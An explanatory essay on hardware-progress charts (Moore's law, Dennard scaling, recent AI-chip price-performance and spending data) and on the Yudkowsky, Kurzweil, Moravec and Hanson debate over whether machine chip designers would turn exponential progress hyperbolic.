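# Extrapolating hardware-progress charts past human-level designers, and what drives the rate of technological progress

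## What hardware-progress charts measure

A hardware-progress chart plots computing performance, or performance per dollar, against calendar date. The vertical axis is nearly always logarithmic, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. For much of the past sixty years, the lines have been straight enough that engineers, investors and futurists have extended them into the future. Humans designed the hardware behind every plotted point. Some of the charts nevertheless continue past the date at which their makers expected machines to match the human brain, when machines would presumably take over the designing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, asked Ray Kurzweil, who drew the best known of these charts, why the trend should continue unchanged after that point. Any answer has to start with what the chart measures, because "computing performance" covers several quantities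 that rose together for decades and then diverged.

### Moore's law and the quantities that share its name

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published a short article called *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in the trade magazine *Electronics*. An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors (tiny electrical switches) and other parts. Moore argued that in any given year, a certain number of components per chip makes each component cheapest. With fewer components, the package costs too much per component, and with more, defects ruin too many chips. The cheapest number had been doubling about every year. Using a handful of data points, Moore extended the trend for a decade, from roughly 60 components to 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. The popular figure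 of 18 months came from his Intel colleague David House, who was talking about performance and so counted faster transistors as well as more of them.

Strictly, then, Moore's law is the regular doubling of transistors per chip. Loosely, people use the name for at least four things:

- transistor density, the number of transistors in each square millimetre of silicon
- serial speed, the rate at which one processor works through a chain of instructions in which each step waits for the one before
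- operations per second, the total for a whole chip with all its parts working side by side
- price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar buys (for graphics chips, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts exactly this, adjusted for inflation)

These rose together for so long because of a physical relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage are reduced by the same factor, the transistor switches faster by that factor, while its area and power consumption both fall by the factor squared. Heat per square millimetre therefore stays the same. Each generation of chips shrank transistors by a factor of about 1.4, so manufacturers could fit twice as many in the same space and run them 40 per cent faster without producing more heat.

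Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it ended around 2005. When designers pushed the supply voltage much below one volt, current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. Because the voltage could no longer fall, denser chips at higher clock speeds ran hotter. Clock speeds had climbed from under a megahertz in the early 1970s to more than three gigahertz, and twenty years later they are still below ten gigahertz. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts the growth of single-processor performance at 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, a doubling every 20 months, and at about 3.5 per cent a year after 2015, a doubling every 20 years.

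Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors for more processing units that work in parallel. These units speed up a job only if it can be divided into independent pieces. Neural networks consist mostly of very large matrix multiplications, which divide well, so graphics chips (GPUs) became the standard hardware for AI. A chart of serial speed therefore bends sharply at about 2004, while a chart of operations per second per dollar has no comparable bend. Much of the disagreement about whether Moore's law is dead arises because some people mean serial speed and others mean operations per second per dollar.

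### Reading the charts

On a logarithmic axis, each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten. The doubling time between two points is the number of years between them divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their values. For example, Intel's 4004 processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. The ratio is about 35 million, or 25 doublings, and 51 years divided by 25 is almost exactly the two years of Moore's law.

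The agreement is partly luck. The 4004 covered about 12 square millimetres of silicon and the H100 covers 814, so six of the 25 doublings came from making the chip bigger. The other 19 came from density, which doubled once every 2.7 years. Both rates are correct, but extrapolating them over another 51 years would give growth estimates that differ by a factor of around 70.

A straight line on such a chart is exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. At 10 per cent a year, 100 becomes 110, then 121, then about 133, and the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the level reached. For example, a quantity might start at 1 and grow at 10 per cent a year, with the rate rising smoothly to 20 per cent when the quantity reaches 2 and 40 per cent when it reaches 4. The first doubling takes five years, the second two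 and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the formula goes to infinity at year ten. No physical quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic formula always fails before its end date. Early on, though, a hyperbola can be hard to tell from an exponential, since both look nearly straight over a short stretch of the chart.

Two more terms help explain why one kind of growth or the other might occur. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more engineers yield half a per cent more finished designs, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the engineers yields about 41 per cent more designs. A feedback loop occurs when a technology's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Chip design already has a mild feedback loop,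 because engineers lay out each generation of processors with software that runs on the previous one. The effect of a loop depends on its strength. If a gain of 10 units makes possible a further gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total approaches 20 but never exceeds it. If each gain instead makes possible one that is a fifth larger (10, then 12, then 14.4), the total grows without limit. A chart of performance against date doesn't show the elasticity, the strength of the loop, or how much research effort went into each doubling.

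### The brain marks

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, both added biological landmarks to charts of computer price-performance. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since the days of mechanical calculators and marked the scale with animals from worm to monkey to human. He expected cheap machines to reach the human mark in the 2020s. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

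Kurzweil's line curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that price-performance doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end, and he projected that this acceleration would continue. Going from one brain to ten billion in 26 years takes about 33 doublings, or one about every nine months, which is faster than anything in his historical data. However, he fitted the curve to what human designers had achieved, and it has no separate term for machines that start to do the design work.

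The marks rest on rough estimates. Moravec started from the retina because robot vision researchers knew that detecting edges and motion as well as the eye does took roughly a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, so he multiplied by that and rounded up to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶, which is 200 times Moravec's figure. Later estimates vary even more. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought the requirement most likely lay between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered copying a brain in detail instead of matching its performance. They estimated that simulating firing neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second, and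 far more if the chemistry matters.

When the line is steep, a large error in the estimate causes only a modest error in the date, which is the best argument for drawing such marks. Even so, with a doubling time of 1.7 years, Carlsmith's range spans more than two decades.

That doubling time is a current measurement by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware, and its data can also be used to check the two forecasts. By the end of 2025, buyers of AI chips were getting an average of about 1.4 × 10¹² "bit-operations" per second for each dollar. This unit multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation, so that chips with different number formats can be compared. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 8 bits. Moravec's human mark is just below that, so hardware reached it on his schedule. Kurzweil's is about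 100 times above it, or nearly seven doublings, so at the current pace hardware would reach it in the late 2030s rather than in 2023. (Inflation since 2001 accounts for about one of the seven.) The comparison favours the hardware because it uses peak speeds, leaves out the server around the chip, and assumes 8-bit operations. At 32 bits, the usual width when Moravec wrote, a thousand dollars of hardware would still fall short of even his mark.

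Hardware can pass a mark on the chart without matching the ability of a human mind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, each of which peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits. By Moravec's estimate, that hardware equals some 400 million human brains, and by Kurzweil's, some two million. It did not add anything like that many minds to the world. An able mind also needs a program, which has to come from research and training, and the vertical axis measures neither. Raw speed does not track useful work either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps) grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while their raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

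### Better chips and more money

Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. The series divides the combined peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Growth was 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly a doubling per year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Twelve quarters that include such a jump are a weak basis for estimating a trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower rate since the early 2010s, a doubling about every two and a half years, or some 32 per cent a year.

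The longer record also includes a gain from using fewer bits per operation, which engineers cannot repeat many times. Each halving of the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

Total capacity grows much faster than price-performance, though the commonly quoted rate changed during 2026. In January, Epoch AI fitted a line to quarterly sales of AI chips since 2022, measured in H100-equivalents, and found growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. In late October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, estimated a slower rate of 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. The earlier fit included the surge of 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as buyers rushed for hardware after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since, but the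 evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin. Both rates describe the computing power sold each quarter, not the installed stock, which roughly tripled in 2025.

Growth in capacity is the product of two things, better value per dollar and more dollars. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, added up by year, separate them:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
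|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024 nearly all of the growth in new capacity came from higher spending. In 2025 better chips contributed slightly more than half, though that share depends on the unit. Measured in H100-equivalents, which count only 8-bit operations, new capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 instead of 3.1, because the newest Blackwell chips gained most of their extra speed at 4 bits. Over the whole period, the growth of 2.5 times a year is the product of about 1.5 from better chips and 1.7 from spending. The spending factor is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the largest cloud companies are raising their investment by 70 per cent a year. The pattern is similar for single machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) surveys more than 500 systems from 2019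 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5 times a year while their hardware cost doubled annually.

The distinction between total capacity and price-performance matters when extrapolating. Investment in AI hardware and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost one per cent of gross world product. At 70 per cent growth a year, it would equal the whole of today's world output in under nine years. Total capacity therefore cannot keep growing at its present rate for long unless economic growth or chip improvement becomes far faster, whereas price-performance has no such built-in limit.

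Computation per dollar also depends on price, though, and prices rose in 2026. By May the cost of renting a GPU for an hour had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year. From 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rate for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, and for the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Figures that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz took from the data company Ornn show larger increases, but two articles report them differently. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* has the rent of an H200 up 160 per cent since January and that of an H100 up 35 per cent. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same source for rises of 143 and 54 per cent, after a fall in the first quarter. On either set of figures, renters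 got less computation per dollar from the same chip in October than in January, with no change in the engineering.

Memory prices have risen further. Contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer, rose by about 80 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 per cent in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Together, these increases multiplied the price by about two and a half in six months. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the market-research firm TrendForce expects conventional DRAM to rise another 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. The 49 per cent trend does not yet reflect any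 of this. Its data stop at the end of 2025, and it holds most chips at a single purchase price throughout.

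## The argument that machine designers would change the trend

### The exchange with Kurzweil

The chart behind Yudkowsky's question extended the trend set by human engineers past a $1,000 computer with the power of one human brain, to one with the power of a thousand brains and then a billion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Kurzweil whether it made sense to extend the human record that far. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that better chips might become harder to design at the same rate as the machines became better at designing them, in which case the dates on the chart would still hold.

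The only account of this conversation is Yudkowsky's, published about twelve years later. He labels the speaker "Kurzweil2001" because Kurzweil was answering off the cuff and may have changed his mind since. Yudkowsky also could not find the exact chart again. The reply is therefore weak evidence of Kurzweil's considered view. Still, it expresses the assumption behind drawing any such line, that the trend is fixed and the designers, whoever they are, do whatever it takes to stay on it.

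Yudkowsky starts from the designers instead. Over the decades, people thought of inventions, ran experiments, built tools and wrote software to help lay out the next chip. Plotting the amount of this work behind each improvement would give a difficulty curve, which shows how much research each further improvement requires rather than when it arrives. On this view, Moore's law records how quickly human engineers moved along the curve. They took about 18 months per doubling, according to the popular figure Yudkowsky uses, and engineers who worked faster should take less time.

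If machine designers get twice as much thinking done in a calendar month after each doubling of chip speed, doublings will keep arriving every 18 months only if each takes twice as much thinking as the last. The first would take 18 months of thinking, the next 36 and the next 72. Once the designers had a billion times their original capacity, a single doubling would take 1.5 billion years of thought. If the same rule had applied in the past, human engineers working at a constant rate would have needed 18 months for one doubling, three years for the next and six for the one after. Chip speed would then have risen by the same amount each year, instead of by the same percentage as it actually did. So for the 18-month pace to continue, the work per doubling would have had to stay level while humans did it and start climbing just as machines took over, which Yudkowsky calls a "specific unsupported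 miraculous irregularity". He accepts that difficulty might jump at some date but sees no reason why it should be that one, and until the jump came the machines would make whatever gains were available.

The historical half of this argument assumes that research effort was constant, but the number of people working on chips grew enormously. Improving chips therefore became harder over time, which weakens the argument. It still holds if chip performance grew faster than research effort, and Yudkowsky notes that Intel's investment grew exponentially but doubled more slowly than the power of its chips.

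Kurzweil's position has better defences than the one he gave on the spot. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one technology reached its limits, another took over and price-performance kept rising. A trend that survives four such changes does not seem to depend on any one engineering method. Yudkowsky adds an argument that he notes Kurzweil did not make. People have decades of measurements of Moore's law and no experience of superintelligence, so perhaps a forecaster should trust the measurements over any theory of what superintelligent designers would do. But human brains designed all five technologies, so nobody has yet tested whether the trend would hold with a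 different kind of designer.

Another defence is that the industry planned its progress around a schedule. Kurzweil's essay mentions the view of Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law is "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chipmakers and their suppliers did plan around a shared schedule, and Yudkowsky allows that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep to it. If so, calendar time partly explains the rate of progress, and a firm with better designers might use them to cut costs instead of producing chips earlier. That would last only as long as no firm saw an advantage in getting ahead of the schedule.

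### Running the engineers on their own chips

To show how much depends on the designers, Yudkowsky offers an extrapolation that is as naive as Kurzweil's but points in the opposite direction. It assumes the researchers are programs that run at human speed on today's chips and move to each new generation as soon as it is ready. The first doubling takes them 18 months. They then run at twice human speed, so the second doubling, which also needs 18 months of thinking, takes nine calendar months. The third takes four and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, in which infinitely many doublings occur.

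This version assumes the researchers keep their old speed until a doubling is complete. If they instead speed up with each small improvement, the end arrives sooner. Let v be the speed of the chips, and so of the researchers, as a multiple of the starting speed. Let s be subjective months and t calendar months.

- Researchers at speed v fit v months of thinking into each calendar month, so ds/dt = v.
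- Moore's law holds in subjective time, so chips improve by a constant percentage per month of thinking: dv/ds = kv. For an 18-month doubling time, k is ln 2 divided by 18, or about 0.0385.
- Multiplying the two rates gives the improvement per calendar month: dv/dt = kv².

With human researchers, ds/dt would stay at 1 and the last equation would be dv/dt = kv, which is ordinary exponential growth. The extra factor of v makes the growth hyperbolic. Starting from v = 1, the solution is v = 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity when kt reaches 1, after 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

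| Chip speed reached | Human designers | Machine designers, upgraded at each doubling | Machine designers, upgraded continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 4× | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 8× | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 1,024× | 15 years | just under 36 months | 25.9 months |
| Infinite | never | 36 months | 26 months |

Yudkowsky does not believe these figures. By the eleventh doubling, the stepwise version leaves the designers about 13 hours, while a silicon wafer spends months in the factory. He doubts that real progress would follow even a roughly hyperbolic shape before it ran into physical limits. He had worked through the same scenario in a 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where he called it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and listed its assumptions. The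 scenario assumes that investors and customers also live on the chips, so the whole economy speeds up together; that robots give the researchers hands and sensors that speed up on the same schedule; that chips have not reached their physical limits; and that minds run faster when hardware becomes more parallel. The last assumption matters because serial speed, as clock rates show, has barely improved in twenty years.

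Yudkowsky keeps a weaker claim, that if researchers could use the results of their work to speed up their own thinking, chips ought to improve substantially faster than they do now. The old trend would then be a minimum for the new one. He supports this with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at no more than 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation gives off around a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires. Physics therefore seems to permit a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, without exotic kinds of computer. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky doubts that a community of these minds would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of hardware, since that would be one and a half million years for them.

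It is very hard to believe that the doubling time would still be 18 months if the designers thought a million times faster. Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that the doubling time must depend on the designers somehow, but not how strongly. He limits the example to thinking that does not have to wait on the outside world. If experiments and factories account for most of the 18 months, a million-fold increase in thinking speed might save only a few months.

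The 2008 post also gives a more general version of the argument that does not need Moore's law to continue. It starts with R, the curve that chip speed would be expected to follow if humans went on designing chips, and supposes that the researchers live through the same history at the speed of their own chips. This gives dy/dt = R(y), where y is subjective time. Yudkowsky supposes, for instance, that an obstacle stalls progress for ten years. Researchers running at 100 times human speed would get past it in about five weeks. If physics stops progress permanently, they reach the same limit as humans would, only earlier. Someone who thinks Moore's law is ending can therefore accept the argument in full, because it concerns how fast the designers make progress and leaves open where that progress ends.

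### Kurzweil's equations and Moravec's

Kurzweil considered feedback too. In the same 2001 essay, he imagines scientists who become a million times more intelligent, work a million times faster, and make a century's progress in an hour. He also gives equations in which computers help design their successors. The resulting curve is still smooth, with no bend where machines overtake people, because of one assumption about how knowledge affects computing power.

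Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a dollar buys, V, is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows exponentially, following dW/dt = cW, with c a constant. But the historical doubling time had been shrinking, so Kurzweil adds spending on computation that also rises exponentially. The result is a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises by a fixed percentage each year. A double exponential becomes extremely steep but stays finite at every date.

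Two years earlier, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) had used the same two quantities and the same loop, but with knowledge multiplying computing power instead of adding to it. In this version V = exp(W), so each equal addition to W raises V by the same percentage. Moravec was thinking of independent innovations. If an algorithm halves the work, a processor layout doubles the computation from a given number of circuits, and a new kind of circuit fits twice as many into the same space, together they increase computing power eightfold.

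He then considers who produces the knowledge. When a fixed number of humans add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. When only computers add to W, at a rate proportional to their speed, V grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date. This is Yudkowsky's dv/dt = kv² in different units. In the case he considers most realistic, humans keep working at a steady pace while computers add a growing contribution, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The computers contribute as much as the humans when V = 1.

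The mixed case is a warning to anyone reading a chart, because the trend would look straight until the last few years before the formula reaches infinity. With an 18-month doubling time, the formula reaches infinity exactly 18 months after machines contribute as much as humans. About five years before that point, machines contribute a tenth as much as humans, and chips are only 10 per cent above the old trend. Nobody would notice that difference on a logarithmic axis that covers many powers of ten. The real world need not follow the formula.

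The combinations work out as follows:

| How power depends on knowledge | Who adds to knowledge | How computing power grows |
|---|---|---|
| V proportional to W | humans, at a steady pace | linearly |
| V proportional to W | computers | exponentially |
| V proportional to W | computers, with exponentially rising spending | double exponentially |
| V = exp(W) | humans, at a steady pace | exponentially |
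| V = exp(W) | computers | hyperbolically |
| V = W² | computers | hyperbolically |

Kurzweil and Moravec explain the same historical exponential growth in different ways. In Moravec's equations, steady human work produced it, and growth will become hyperbolic when computers take over the research. In Kurzweil's, steady human work could only have produced linear growth, so computers must have been driving progress all along. The takeover therefore won't change the trend, because in effect it has already happened. We cannot tell from the historical chart alone which of them is right.

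Others have defended something like Kurzweil's reading. In *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blogger objected that the engineers behind Moore's law did not stay the same. Their genes may not have changed, but their education, software, instruments and networks kept improving, so the blogger concluded that the intelligence explosion is already under way. Tim Tyler, a commenter on the 2008 debate, had argued more briefly that the feedback loop is already closed because chip engineers use computers.

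A thought experiment by Yudkowsky helps to separate the two readings. Suppose that in 2008 somebody had given Intel's engineers computers from 2018, sealed so that they could not learn from the design. In Kurzweil's equations, the rate of new knowledge is proportional to computing power. Ten years of Moore's law, at 18 months per doubling, multiplies computing power by about 100, so the equations, taken literally, imply that the engineers would have learned a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky guessed that a doubling would have taken perhaps 17 months instead of 18. He had no inside knowledge and invited anyone at Intel to correct him, but a small effect is far easier to believe than a hundredfold one, because the engineers would still have had the same brains. If the researchers had been programs, chips from six doublings ahead would have made all their work go 64 times as fast. The blogger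 is right that better tools and schooling account for part of the historical pace, but a designer who uses a computer gains much less from a faster one than a designer who runs on it.

Moravec called his starting assumption, V = exp(W), "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and because searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computation. When he tried weaker versions, with the square root or even the fourth root of W in the exponent, computing power still became infinite at a finite date. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he reduced the relation to V = W. V = W² again made computing power infinite at a finite date, and that relation requires no unusual assumptions, since it would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

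In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil shows that if knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to W raised to a power a, any a above 1 makes knowledge infinite at a finite date, and a higher a makes that date earlier. He also concedes that making V merely proportional to W is conservative, since innovations usually multiply one another's effects. He keeps the double exponential because it fits the data so far and because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

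Neither reason is a strong defense of the chart. Finite resources mean that hyperbolic growth must eventually break down, but they would also end ordinary exponential growth, and growth could be very fast before then. The chart's fit is to data that come entirely from the period of human designers, and the formula that Kurzweil fitted to them in 2001 has only one input, the calendar year. In that formula, the growth rate of price-performance rises 3.4-fold per century. The doubling time is about 11 months in 2023, his date for reaching the computing power of one human brain, and 7 months in 2059, when he expected one cent to buy the computing power of the whole human race. Computing power per dollar rises a quadrillion-fold between those dates, but its growth rate less than doubles. That is hard to reconcile with scientists making a century's progress in an hour.

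### Earlier statements of the argument

The idea is much older than the exchange with Kurzweil. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument was about ability. He thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but he gave no timetable for the explosion itself.

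In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, assumed that the efficiency of computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the research community, and that people spend a fixed sum every year on machines that join it as researchers. As machines become cheaper, the same money buys more researchers, who make machines cheaper still. In the resulting equation, efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the infinity point.

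The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a much wider audience. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the version reprinted as *Technological Singularity* (2013), he identifies the creation of such intelligence as the precise cause of the coming change. For Vinge, then, continued acceleration of technology would not cause the change by itself.

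Yudkowsky's halving series dates from 1996. In *Staring into the Singularity*, he started with a two-year doubling time, so the doublings took two years, then one, then six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separated two arguments that these writers had often treated as one. He called the first the "speed explosion", in which faster chips make faster designers, and credited it to Solomonoff and Yudkowsky. The second, the intelligence explosion, requires that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yield an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design, a premise he called the proportionality thesis. If the thesis holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and after 25 generations the improvement is more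 than tenfold. If each gain is only half the size of the one before, the series levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point.

A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Designers might keep getting faster without ever having a better idea than a human could, or each generation might be smarter than the last but take longer to produce. A hardware-progress chart bears most directly on the speed explosion, because the designers' speed is closely related to the quantity on the vertical axis. The chart doesn't measure intelligence in the sense Good and Chalmers had in mind.

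### Trusting the trend or the mechanism

The disagreement behind the equations is about method. A sceptic can fairly object that no one has ever measured "difficulty" or "knowledge". Anyone can count the transistors on a chip in a given year, so extrapolating that count at least starts from measured data. Yudkowsky sets out this objection in full and answers it with the Lucas critique from economics.

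In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that in almost a century of British data, wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists took this relationship, the Phillips curve, to mean that a government could accept a little more inflation in return for a little less unemployment. But people had been setting wages and prices on the assumption that inflation would stay moderate. When the authorities in the United States let it rise, workers and firms came to expect higher inflation and built it into their contracts. The curve shifted, and by 1975 inflation and unemployment were both above 8 per cent. In 1976 Robert Lucas drew the general lesson that a regularity observed under one policy may disappear under another, because the behaviour that produced it depended on the policy. To predict what a new policy will do, one has to model the causes of that behaviour.

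Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. The trend was observed while human engineers designed chips, and replacing them changes the conditions that produced it. Lucas's reasoning gives grounds for distrusting the old curve, but it does not show which way the curve will move. To predict the direction, Yudkowsky needs his further premise that faster thinking speeds up chip design.

Yudkowsky also describes a case in which someone who understood the mechanism predicted better than anyone could have by extending a chart. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was withdrawing a control rod from a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, and someone with only the chart would have expected the same again. Fermi knew the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced, and before the next pull he announced that this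 time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The average was then 1.0006, barely above the threshold of 1. Yudkowsky offers the story as an illustration and says that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. This weakens the story as support for his method, since Fermi could rely on a causal model because he had measured what went into it.

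Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, pressed this point in the 2008 debate. He favours the outside view, a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on forecasting. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture the shops they will visit, because picturing the details makes them more optimistic. Project planners tend to make the same mistake, while outsiders who know only how long similar projects took make more accurate predictions.

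In the post *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson extends the lesson to theories. He argues that concepts are easy to invent, and far too easy to invent for a distant future where no observation can contradict them, so we should first test them where data are plentiful. For example, someone with a theory of how Einstein had his insights should check it on common insights before applying it to a handful of geniuses. Hanson preferred to reason from economic growth theory, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing with evidence, whereas Yudkowsky's picture of recursive self-improvement was new and had passed no such test.

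Hanson's post *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* criticises the equations themselves. A start-up might survey many models of demand for its product and find that sales explode in half of them and stay low in the rest. It would be wrong to conclude that the chance of an explosion is a half, or even one in a thousand, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Feedback loops are just as common in ordinary growth. A larger population produces more inventors, and cheap transport widens markets, which supports more specialised transport. Such loops rarely accelerate for long, and Hanson thinks a basic reason is that people make the easiest improvements first.

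Hanson also cited Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. The team had the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing working by 1968. It was hard to imagine better conditions for a runaway loop, yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that the loop was weak because the tools did not make the team's minds work any faster or better.

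Yudkowsky asked in return how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This concession weakens his case, because it means the rule of relying on tested concepts can fail for the kind of event in dispute.

The outside view, as Hanson applies it, does not support a straight line either. He looks to the great changes in the rate of growth, of which he counts perhaps four: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans two million years ago, farming ten thousand years ago and industry two hundred years ago. Growth was fairly steady between these changes and much faster after each one. He estimates that the hunter-gatherer economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years and the farming economy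 every 900 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. The last two transitions thus multiplied the growth rate by about 280 and 60, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson himself estimated a week to a month in a 2008 post and a month to a year in an earlier paper. He expected the transition to take a few years at most and thought it would be well overdue within a century.

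The result is fragile because it rests on so few transitions, and it also depends on having chosen the right comparison. Yudkowsky points out that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different one. Kurzweil treats Moore's law itself as the obvious comparison, which predicts a continuing trend, while Hanson uses economic transitions, which predict a sudden jump. A participant in an online discussion placed the subject among "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of zero. The method gives no way to choose among these. The choice hardly matters when predicting this year's Christmas shopping, which closely resembles last year's. But when sensible people disagree about what an event resembles, Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that it differs too much from past events for the method to work. He grants that causal models are hard to fit to sparse data and can go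 badly wrong, but people who disagree about causes can at least look for evidence on each proposed cause.

How far ahead a forecast reaches also matters. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accepts that a line that has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two. The people and methods behind the trend hardly change in that time. Kurzweil's chart, by contrast, extended decades past the date when he expected machines to match the brain.

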